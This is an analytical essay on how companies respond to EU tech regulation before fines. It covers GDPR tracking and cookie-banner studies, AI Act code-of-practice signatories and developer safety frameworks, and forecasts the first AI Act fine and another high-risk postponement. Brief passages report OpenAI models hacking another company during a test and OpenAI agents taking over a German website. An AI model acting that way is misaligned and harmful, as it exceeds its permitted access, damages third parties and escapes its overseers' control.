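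Colorado's delay complicates the explanation for the EU's. The state's attorney general alone was to enforce its law, which required no certificates and did not depend on a European standards body or 27 governments. Legislators still moved the date twice, under pressure from technology companies and with a governor who had signed the law with reservations. Missing standards or certifiers are a good reason to doubt a deadline, but a deadline can also fail when companies have everything they need to comply, because the people who set it have changed their minds.

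## Do companies change before they are punished?

Many websites changed within days of the GDPR beginning to apply in May 2018, about 30 months before the first large cookie fines. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018. Authorities don't announce when companies change their behaviour, so researchers have to measure it.

### Websites in May 2018

Websites are unusually easy to study because a browser can record every outside company, or vendor, that a page contacts, such as an advertising network or a service that counts visits. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, did this for 27,303 popular websites, loading each home page 14 times between 23 May and 3 December 2018 through a French connection without clicking anything. The average site used 14.5 vendors just before the GDPR began to apply and 12.4 a week later, a fall of 14.9%.

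Three quarters of that fall happened between the scan of 23–24 May and the scan of 25–28 May. Site owners had two years to prepare, but most waited until the last moment, as many makers of medical devices later did. By December the average was back to 14.9 vendors.

The three economists modelled the number of vendors on site *i* in week *t* as

vendors = μ + θᵢ + λₜ + error

where μ is the average just before the law applied, θᵢ is how far that site usually is from the average, and λₜ is the change since then across all sites. The model compares each site with itself, so it doesn't matter that a newspaper always uses more vendors than a bank. But λₜ also includes anything else that affected websites in week *t*. Over a few days in May this hardly matters, since it is difficult to think of another reason for thousands of sites to drop vendors at once.

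Vendor use had grown by 6% in the year before the GDPR applied. Another half-year of growth at that rate would have raised the average number of vendors from 14.5 to about 14.9, the actual figure in December. By this rough calculation, the law's effect on the total had almost disappeared by then. Advertising vendors, the part of the industry regulators had criticised most, were an exception. Their number fell by 24% in the first week and was still 6% down in December.

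Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, found a more lasting effect by using a comparison group. They followed 294 publishers from May 2017 to December 2019 and calculated

effect = (change at publishers under the GDPR) − (change at other publishers)

The number of trackers rose in both groups, but less at the publishers under the GDPR. They ended up with about four fewer trackers each (14.79%) than they would otherwise have had, which implies about 23 instead of 27. Someone who compared these publishers only with their own past would have found an increase and could have concluded that the law failed.

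The 14.79% estimate assumes that the law didn't affect the comparison publishers, but it probably did. Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found that sites aimed at audiences outside the EU also cut their connections to third-party companies. If the comparison publishers did the same, the true effect was larger than the estimate. The studies also disagree about advertising trackers. Miller and his co-authors found only a limited effect on them, while Johnson's team found the most persistent effect in that category.

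The fall in third-party cookies in May 2018 is well established, but its size a year later is uncertain. *Characterising Third Party Cookie Usage in the EU after GDPR* (2019) reports a 10% drop in these cookies on UK websites after the GDPR began to apply, but little sign of a drop in the browsing histories of real users.

### Apps and newspapers

The largest effect anyone has attributed to the GDPR is on mobile apps. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in the Google Play store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps left the store when the law took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2%.

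Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of those apps itself. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to support a recent version of its software, and in 2018 it began its first large removal of old apps. Its store lost roughly 600,000 apps in March and April 2018, before the GDPR applied, and another 750,000 between 19 May and October. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, had no similarly large drop. It went from 2.03 million apps to 1.96 million between the second and third quarters of 2018, in line with an existing decline.

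Janßen and her co-authors considered Google's policy changes and concluded that they came too early or too late to explain the exits, but they appear to have missed the clear-out. Their survey of 650 German app developers is better evidence that the GDPR had some effect. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey left out developers who had gone out of business, so it could understate the losses. Even so, it offers little support for blaming the law for the loss of a third of the store's apps.

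Newspapers in the United States reacted more visibly. *More than 1,000 U.S. news sites are still unavailable in Europe* (South, 2018) reported that August that about a third of the 100 largest blocked European visitors instead of complying with the GDPR. The researcher Joseph O'Connor counted 1,071 blocked sites, most of them American, according to TechRadar's *Over 1,000 US news sites still unavailable in EU following GDPR*. By 20 March 2019 his count of American sites was 1,129, according to Truth on the Market, a blog critical of the law.

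The cause is much clearer than for the apps, because some publishers explained their decisions. Lee Enterprises, an American newspaper group, said its sites attracted too few Europeans to justify the cost of complying, according to an extract published by the Social Science Research Council. These publishers acted months before the first large GDPR fine, but they stopped serving Europeans and changed nothing for anyone else. A count of companies that "responded to the law" would include them, although their readers got no extra privacy.

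Fear of the maximum fine could also lead to changes that the law may not have required. In 2018, Vienna's housing authority planned to remove about 220,000 name tags from its buildings because officials worried about fines of up to €20m. It stopped after removing 11,000, following a public backlash and conflicting legal advice.

### Does a fine on one company change the others?

Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, come closest to answering this. They used web archives to reconstruct the cookie banners of 11,364 websites in 30 countries at 25 points between September 2018 and September 2024. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the share with both an "accept" and a "reject" option rose from 2.94% to 30.66%.

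At the end of 2021 the CNIL fined Google €150m and Facebook €60m because refusing cookies on their sites was harder than accepting them. By March 2022, 16.08% more French websites offered a way to refuse, and another 21.69% did so by September. The researchers saw no similar rise after the CNIL published its draft recommendation in January 2020, after it fined Google and Amazon in December 2020, or after the grace period ended in March 2021. The December 2020 fines were for placing cookies without asking, so they gave other companies less reason to add a reject button.

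Google announced a redesigned banner in April 2022 and then introduced it across the EU, not only in France. Some French sites may have changed their banners because they were copying Google rather than because they feared the CNIL, and we can't tell which from the timing. The French sample is also small. Only 81 of the 500 French sites had a banner throughout, so each of the two jumps came from fewer than 20 sites.

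Differences between countries suggest a weaker role for fines:

| Country | Cookie cases | Total fines | National guidelines | Sites with a reject option, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 15 | none recorded | 2020 | 60.6% |
| Austria | 19 | none recorded | 2023 | 44.4% |
| Spain | 74 | €37.0m | 2019, 2020, 2023 | 43.2% |
| Slovakia | none recorded | none recorded | none recorded | 42.7% |
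| France | 43 | €645.3m | 2020 | 42.0% |
| Netherlands | 14 | €1.2m | 2019 | 25.8% |
| Bulgaria | none recorded | none recorded | none recorded | 14.1% |

Denmark did best, although only its courts can impose GDPR fines. Across the countries, the average share of sites with a reject option had a correlation of 0.42 with the number of cases (about 18% of the variation between countries) and 0.62 with having published guidelines (about 38%). Neither correlation shows cause, since a country that cares about privacy may have both an active regulator and careful website owners. The largest increase, from December 2023 to September 2024, did not follow any obvious fine.

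One of the researchers, Vincent Toubiana, works at the CNIL, which has an interest in showing that its fines work. The archive method recovered only about half of the banners the team found by hand, and the software misses about a third of banners without a reject option. These errors make the percentages uncertain, but they would explain the jump in 2022 only if they had suddenly changed that year.

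Companies also responded to pressure that involved no fine. In May 2021 noyb contacted the owners of 500 websites that used banners from the supplier OneTrust, before filing formal complaints. By August, 42% had fixed the problems. A letter about a fault on their own site gives owners a much clearer reason to act than news of Google's fine.

*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) found that the decline in visits to websites across Europe was deepest in months seven to nine after the GDPR took effect, a period that included the €50m fine on Google in January 2019. But visits were already falling, and we can't tell from a single event whether the fine made the decline worse.

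### Who signed the AI code of practice

These findings don't transfer easily to AI. Most studies of the GDPR's effects concern advertising technology, and the CNIL (2025) warns against generalising from it to other industries. There are also only a few large AI developers. Outsiders can't check how these companies test models the way they can check a website by loading it, and the earliest evidence of how the companies responded to the AI Act is a list of signatures.

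The Commission published a voluntary code of practice three weeks before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Independent experts wrote the code, which sets out one way to meet those duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of these models, and a third on safety and security is for the few with the most advanced ones. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that some 26 companies had signed by 1 August, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Anthropic also signed.

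Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* adds that Meta considered the code stricter than the AI Act. According to TechInformed, Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the rest as "overreach", and no Chinese companies were on the list of signatories. Companies that don't sign must still show in some other way that they comply with the act.

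Signing the code was partly a way to lower the risk of punishment. The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that they could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. OpenAI called the code a workable way to meet the rules and grow in Europe. Mistral signed even though it had recently asked the EU to delay the AI Act for two years. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a company approves of the law or has changed its models.

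The list of full signatories on the European Commission's website has since shrunk from 28 names in an earlier copy to 21 in the later one. Eight small organisations no longer appear on it and one new signatory has joined, but all the large developers remain.

The code requires little to be made public. Signatories fill in a documentation form for each model, mainly for regulators and companies that build on the model. Developers of the most advanced models also write a safety framework and a report on each model for the AI Office, but must publish summaries only where this would help assess or reduce a serious risk. The only document every developer must publish is a summary of training data, which the act itself requires, and many still lacked a proper one a year later.

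Mätzler describes the Commission's supervision in the first year, before it could fine anyone, as very cooperative. He says the requests of August 2026 showed that the AI Office expected developers to have used that year to draft their documents, appoint a representative in the EU, and either sign the code or follow its chapters in another way.

### Products held back from Europe

Technology companies have also responded to EU law by launching products later in Europe. Google left the EU out when it expanded its Bard chatbot to most of the world in May 2023, and launched it there that July after talks with the Irish data protection authority. Meta launched its social network Threads in the EU in December 2023, five months after its US launch. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its new AI features in the EU that year because of the Digital Markets Act, and they reached European iPhones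 the following spring. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next image-and-text models in the EU, calling the regulatory environment unpredictable.

Bard's delay concerned data protection, Apple blamed a competition law, and Meta's main complaint was about training on Europeans' data under the GDPR. The AI Act was not the main obstacle in any of these cases, and all three were announced before its duties began.

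The companies' explanations for the delays are hard to check. Apple and Meta were both arguing with the Commission about its rules at the time, and a delay that annoys European customers is useful in such an argument. Companies also often launch in the United States first for ordinary commercial reasons. The dates are better evidence. In mid-June 2023 the Irish regulator said Google had not yet given it a detailed briefing on Bard, and the chatbot launched in the EU about a month later, so talks with the regulator probably did delay it.

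The AI Act could affect how companies release models. In October 2026, Meta released Muse Wonder, which it considers a match for ChatGPT and Claude. Constantin (2026) argues in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta's obligations under the act depend on whether it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers of genuinely open models can skip some of the documentation. But that exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, and a model as capable as Meta describes probably would. The exemption therefore gives Meta little reason to publish the weights, and Meta had not announced a decision.

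### Safety documents before and after the rules

If the rules had made AI developers start writing safety policies, the first ones should date from around August 2025. They are older:

| Company | First published framework for severe AI risks | Months before August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 20 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 15 |
| Meta | February 2025 | 6 |
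| xAI (draft) | February 2025 | 6 |

A voluntary promise explains the last two dates better than the AI Act does. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, these companies and others promised to publish such frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The promise wasn't independent of regulation, since governments had organised the summit and the EU had already agreed its law. Meta published its framework on schedule but refused to sign the EU's code five months later.

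Documents written for particular laws came later, usually just before a deadline. California's law on the most advanced AI models took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework. In December 2025, Anthropic published one for that law. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026), dated two days before the Commission's power to fine began, reports that OpenAI set out how its safety work matched the EU code. Both companies acted close to a deadline, as websites did in 2018.

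These dates show when companies published, but not whether they tested their models any differently. It would be better to compare one company's reports on successive models, looking at how many dangerous abilities it tested for, how long it tested, and whether the results delayed a release. That could still mislead, because newer models can do more and would need more testing even without a law. The clearest legal effect may be that California now requires large developers to keep a framework, which before 2026 they could withdraw at any time.

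### What else was pushing the developers

In the second half of 2026, events came so close together that dates alone can't show what changed the companies' conduct. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked another company during a test. The Commission gained the power to fine on 2 August and sent its first requests that month. On 30 September, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a plan based on independent audits and internal controls. Two weeks later, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The website studies covered thousands of sites and one important date, while this case has six companies and at least five important dates.

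The White House plan has no legal force but covers much the same ground as the EU's rules, so if a company hires outside auditors in 2027, it may be unclear whether the plan or the rules prompted the change. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that by June OpenAI, Google and others were already voluntarily submitting their latest models to American officials for review, and the White House was pressing Meta to join. *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026) reports that in August Meta accepted the EU's separate code on labelling AI-generated content. That code is narrower than the one Meta had refused, and it came out when the Commission would soon be able to impose fines.

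Some companies probably signed early to satisfy customers. IBM, ServiceNow and Microsoft sell to large organisations whose lawyers ask whether a product complies, and being on the Commission's list helps them answer. Competition can instead lead companies to weaken their safeguards. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

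Anthropic has made two changes that neither the AI Act nor any American federal law required. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its makers intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

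Regulators may still have influenced the decision. The FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives only weeks before, and Anthropic had warned that the investigation could change how it designs its models, though not that it already had. A company under investigation also has good reason to look careful. But Anthropic had published a safety policy years before the investigation, so a forecaster who treats the delay as an effect of regulation would probably overestimate how much a subpoena would affect a company less interested in safety.

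### Paperwork or a different product?

Critics of technology regulation often argue that companies respond with documents and consent forms but don't change their products. Much of the GDPR evidence supports them. In 2018 the use of privacy-compliance vendors more than doubled, while the total number of vendors returned to its old level. Dimova and colleagues found that the share of websites with a banner from a specialist supplier rose from 11.60% to 40.29% by 2024, but that suppliers did little to make banners lawful. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that the structure of the tracking industry is largely unaffected.

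Even so, the banners made some difference to what websites did. *The Internet with Privacy Policies* (2021) measured 10,542 European websites before and after their privacy policies were accepted. Before acceptance, 40 trackers were each present on at least 1% of the sites, and afterwards 90 were. More than half of the widespread trackers therefore became common only after a visitor agreed, but the other 40 were already running without consent.

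The clearest product changes followed demands about a specific feature. OpenAI added an age check to ChatGPT after the Italian order. Google redesigned its cookie banner after the French fine and changed its Play Store fees shortly before the Commission's decision. The duty to mark AI-generated content is similarly specific. By August 2026, according to 高, OpenAI had extended its hidden marks to audio, and more than 180 organisations had signed the labelling code. Outsiders can check whether a sound file carries a mark much more easily than whether a company has "assessed and reduced" a systemic risk, so a developer can meet the risk duty by writing a long document without changing its model.

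Regulators can still use such documents later. The FTC can act against deceptive statements, so if a company publishes a promise about how it tests its models, the agency can compare that promise with what the company did. The European Commission can do the same with a signatory's own framework. Companies' lawyers know this, which gives them a reason to keep the promises vague.

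## How should the next AI enforcement date be forecast?

A developer budgeting for the AI Act needs to know how likely enforcement is by a given date, and officials and lawyers rarely provide such estimates. Anyone can make one in five steps: defining the event precisely, checking whether the legal date is likely to change, looking up how long similar events took, adjusting for what differs this time, and assigning a probability to each year. The main example here is the first fine on a provider of a general-purpose AI model, and the second is whether legislators will again postpone the rules for high-risk systems.

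### Why start from past cases

People who plan from the details of their own case tend to be too optimistic. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took about 55, and fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted.

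Reference class forecasting is the usual remedy. The forecaster picks a set of finished cases, looks at the spread of their results, and places the new case within that spread before considering what makes it different. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning scholar, developed the method for construction projects. In his data on 258 transport projects, the 58 railways cost on average 45% more than forecast.

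Public bodies miss legal deadlines about as often as this research would suggest. R Street's *Regulation deadlines created by Congress are meaningless, report says* describes the libertarian think tank's study of the deadlines Congress set for federal agencies over 20 years. Agencies missed 1,400 of the 2,684 deadlines that had a specific date, or 52%. *Compelling Compliance* (Sylvester, 2024) gives nearly the same figure for 1995 to 2014, presumably from the same data, so the two count as one piece of evidence. Its most extreme example is the REAL ID Act of 2005, which set standards for identity cards. The government planned to start rejecting cards that didn't meet those standards in May 2025, 17 years after the first deadline.

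R Street's *Federal agency compliance with congressional regulatory deadlines* cites two narrower counts, in which agencies missed 47% of the deadlines in the 2010 health reform and 78% of those for 159 regulations due in 2011. Agencies meet almost 80% of court-set deadlines, according to R Street's *Federal agencies missed half their congressional deadlines*. The groups that sued monitor court deadlines, whereas Congress can do little about a missed statutory deadline except pass another law. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) found that statutory deadlines speed agencies up only modestly.

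EU governments have a similar record. They had until 17 October 2024 to write the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity into national law, and in late November the Commission opened infringement procedures against 23 of the 27 for failing to do so fully.

These studies measure whether a public body finishes a task on time, so they are directly relevant to the high-risk rules. They provide little evidence about when the first fine will come, because no law sets a date for one. The best reference class for that date is the first large fines under earlier laws.

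### Wording the question

A precise version of the main question is in which year the Commission will first fine a provider of a general-purpose AI model under Article 101 of the AI Act. The year is that of the decision, regardless of the fine's size or any appeal. Preliminary findings and GDPR fines on the same company don't count.

The article covers more than unsafe models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, lists four grounds for a fine: breaking the act's duties, failing to properly answer a request for information, refusing a measure the Commission requested, and denying the Commission access to a model for evaluation.

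Since the summer, the Commission has also had a separate power under Article 75c to fine companies over AI systems, including chatbots built on the maker's own model. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that the procedural rules for this power were still a draft in October, with adoption planned by the end of the year. A fine on OpenAI over ChatGPT might use this power instead of Article 101. The forecast below excludes such fines, and including them should raise its figures by a few points.

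The Commission's power to fine began on schedule on 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so until then the Commission is much more likely to fine a company over a newer model.

### Which clock to use

The first large GDPR fine came about 8 months after the law began to apply, the first Digital Markets Act fines after 13 months, and the first Digital Services Act fine after 27 months. Counting the same lags from August 2026 would put the first AI Act fine in April 2027, September 2027 or November 2028.

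The April date deserves little weight because France's eight months was the fastest result among some 30 national authorities, while the AI Act's model rules have only one enforcer (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The table therefore adds Ireland, whose first large fine took 39 months. It also measures each case from the day the case began. The last column counts from the middle of January 2027, the later of the two months in which Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic.

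| First large fine | Lag, months | Date if counted from August 2026 | Start of case to fine, months | Date if counted from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, France (Google) | 8 | April 2027 | 8 | September 2027 |
| Digital Markets Act (Apple, Meta) | 13 | September 2027 | 13 | February 2028 |
| Digital Services Act (X) | 27 | November 2028 | 24 | January 2029 |
| GDPR, Ireland (WhatsApp) | 39 | November 2029 | 32 | September 2029 |

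The last column, which counts from the start of proceedings, is the better guide. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission opened its cases in the month the duties began, but four months after gaining its powers over AI models, it had not yet opened one. The original starting point gives about even odds of a fine by the end of 2027, since two of the four cases fall before then, but only the French case does when counted from the start of proceedings.

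The opening date is itself a forecast. A 75% chance that proceedings against at least one model provider will open by the end of March 2027 seems fair, because the sources were specific about the timing but allowed for a delay, and the Commission had not decided. If none have opened by then, every date in the last column should move later by at least as many months as the opening has been delayed.

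### What differs this time

The AI Office is small but growing. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reports that it was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* describes about 40 posts the Commission had advertised, probably the same jobs. If so, much of the team announced in July had not yet been hired, and new recruits rarely close a case in their first year.

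Incidents, on the other hand, make it harder for the Commission to do nothing. In September, The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) reported that the Commission had received an incident report about another loss of control, affecting a German website. Days later, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall them (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can also keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement. These measures are separate from fines, so the harshest pressure on a developer could come years before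 the first fine, or without one.

The same regulation follows the Digital Services Act's sequence of proceedings, preliminary findings and a decision. The company has at least 21 days to reply to the findings, in no more than 50 pages, and can ask to see the evidence. The law would allow a fine within a few months, but the Commission's quickest platform case took three months to reach preliminary findings and another ten to reach a fine.

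Before any of this, the Commission can evaluate a model, invite the company to a structured dialogue, or request changes. According to Lawfare, such a dialogue can end in binding commitments instead of a penalty. These options, and the lighter scrutiny that signatories of the code of practice can expect, delay fines on average and make it more likely that a company is never fined.

The date depends largely on which breach regulators pursue first. A case about the summer's hacking incidents would depend on whether a company assessed its risks properly, and lawyers dispute whether the act covers models in testing. The closest comparison is the Commission's work under the Digital Services Act on how Meta handles risks, where preliminary findings came roughly two years or more after proceedings opened. But the August requests also went to companies that had not published a summary of their training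 data. Anyone can check whether a summary exists, much as an investigator can check a website for cookies. With more than 30 companies under scrutiny, a narrow case of this kind could easily lead to enforcement before the better-known ones.

Political pressure is the hardest factor to classify as speeding up or delaying enforcement. Trump has threatened to retaliate for EU fines, but in November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk, the EU hopes a weakened Trump will make a global agreement on AI more likely. The Commission may feel freer to fine American companies, or it may avoid upsetting Washington while it seeks a deal. There is no good reason to prefer either possibility, so the forecast makes no adjustment for politics but spreads its probabilities a little wider.

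### A probability for each year

The chance that no fine ever comes needs its own starting value. All three earlier laws led to a large fine, and a simple rule for small samples, Laplace's rule of succession, turns *k* successes in *n* cases into

chance of success next time = (*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2) = (3 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2) = 80%

That leaves 20% for "never". The figure may be too low, because these laws are in the sample partly because they produced fines. It may also be too high, because the AI Office can fine a company just for a bad answer to a request for information, and it has years to act. The implementing regulation gives it five years from the end of a breach. Each request for information restarts that period, up to ten years in total, or longer if the case goes to court. "Never" therefore means no fine by the end of 2036, when the time limit will normally have passed for any breach that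 ended in 2026.

| First fine under Article 101 | Probability | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | under 1% | under 1% |
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 28% | 38% |
| 2029 | 20% | 58% |
| 2030 | 10% | 68% |
| 2031 to 2036 | 12% | 80% |
| Never | 20% | |

These probabilities are judgements guided by the table of past cases, and another careful forecaster could put any of them several points higher or lower. A fine in 2026 is close to impossible, because even preliminary findings on 7 December would give the company until the last days of the month to reply. The figure for 2027 is only 10% because the Commission would have to beat its fastest platform case. The year 2028 has the highest probability because the Digital Markets Act pace would put a fine in February 2028, and the Digital Services Act pace would put it shortly after the year ends. If a fine comes at all, it is about as likely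 to come before February 2029 as after.

The overall median forecast is August 2029, three years after the power to fine began. That is longer than the Digital Services Act's 27 months, mainly because the forecast includes a 20% chance of no fine.

Each cumulative probability in the table can be scored separately. The 10% chance of a fine by the end of 2027 earns a Brier score of 0.01 if there is no fine by then and 0.81 if there is one. Crowd forecasts looked impressive mostly because they were scored close to the deadline, so a fair test would score the December 2026 version of this table rather than a later revision.

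Revising a forecast still helps anyone who has to plan. The simplest way is to count forward from the latest completed step. In the Commission's cases against Apple, Meta, Google and X, fines came 9 to 18 months after preliminary findings. If the AI Office sent preliminary findings in September 2027, the first fine would most likely fall between June 2028 and March 2029, and the probability of a first fine in 2027 would drop almost to zero.

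### Will the high-risk date move again?

The second question is whether an amendment postponing the high-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring, will take effect before 2 December 2027. An exemption only for small companies would not count.

Few deadlines have been postponed once and then come due again. The device regulation's application date held after one postponement. Legislators moved the transition deadlines for laboratory tests a second time, and Colorado moved its AI law's date a second time by replacing the law. Two of the three were postponed again, which is a high rate, but the sample is tiny, so signs of readiness should carry more weight in this forecast than they did for the fine.

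Progress on technical standards is the most important sign. The Commission asked the European standards bodies to finish by April 2025, but by October 2025 they were aiming for the end of 2026. Another delay of the same length would take them past the middle of 2028. According to Orrick, the omnibus also requires the Commission to ask for unified standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product laws, which adds work for bodies that are already late.

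The other sign is whether national authorities are ready. Only 8 of 27 countries had notified the European Commission of their contact point by March 2026, and in its July announcement the Commission was still reminding member states to designate their authorities properly and give them enough resources. The announcement also showed that the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft. In November, according to Uuk, the Commission also published a draft template for the fundamental rights assessment that some users of high-risk systems must complete, with comments open until 15 January 2027. That leaves over ten months to finish the template, a comfortable margin compared with others under this law.

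The device deadlines were missed for lack of certifiers, but certifiers matter much less for this date because companies can assess most of the listed uses themselves. They matter more for AI built into products, where the rules begin on 2 August 2028. If designating a certifier took as long as the 842-day average under the device rules, a new organisation would have had to apply by 13 April 2026 to be ready. Existing certifiers may be designated faster. Orrick notes that the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to adopt an act clarifying how the AI rules fit with sector laws, so companies could be left without it until the duties start.

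A forecaster could turn the signs into a probability by checking, at the end of June 2027, whether the main standards are available and whether at least 20 countries have notified their contact points. The American record suggests a starting chance of about 50% for each.

| At the end of June 2027 | Chance of this | Chance the date then moves |
|---|---|---|
| Both ready | 25% | 15% |
| Only one ready | 50% | 35% |
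| Neither ready | 25% | 60% |

chance of another postponement = 0.25 × 15% + 0.5 × 35% + 0.25 × 60% ≈ 36%

The 15% in the top row reflects Colorado, where legislators changed their minds even though companies needed no standards or certificates. The 60% is close to the record of two in three. The 50% starting values matter less than they seem to. If the two signs tend to succeed or fail together, with 35% for "both", 35% for "neither" and 30% for "only one", the answer is still about 37%.

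The omnibus took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, so a similar package would have to be proposed by about 27 March 2027 to take effect in time. The emergency extension for medical devices took only 68 days to adopt, which would allow a proposal as late as September. A forecaster should therefore lower the 36% chance of another delay if March passes without a proposal, and cut it to a few per cent if there is still none by the end of October. At 36%, the current date is nearly twice as likely to hold as to move, so a company that stops preparing now is betting on the less likely outcome.

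### Are these cases too few and too different?

Flyvbjerg could compare a new railway with 58 others. This forecast for the AI Act relies on four fines under three other laws, which differ in who enforces them, what they forbid and how hard a breach is to prove. A forecaster who thinks AI cases resemble privacy cases would look to Ireland and expect the first fine in 2029. One who thinks they resemble competition cases would look to Apple and Meta and expect it in early 2028. The data are not enough to tell which comparison is right, and choosing one after seeing the dates makes it easy for forecasters to pick whichever gives the answer they already had.

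The objection is sound, and the order of the 2028 and 2029 figures could easily reverse. The low figure for 2027 is more reliable, because removing any one case leaves at most one that would have led to a fine that year, and that case comes from the fastest of some 30 national authorities. A developer can rely on the 2027 figure to plan that year's budget, but shouldn't treat 2028 as the year to expect a fine.

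Even a weak reference class is more useful than the usual alternative, which is an official's statement that the Commission will take every necessary step or a headline about an investigation, neither of which gives a date. In the four cases, the wait ranged from 8 to 39 months, which is too wide to support a confident forecast of either a short or a long wait. Each new fine under the platform laws will add a case from the same enforcer, and the first decision under Article 101 will be a better guide to the second than any of the cases used here.
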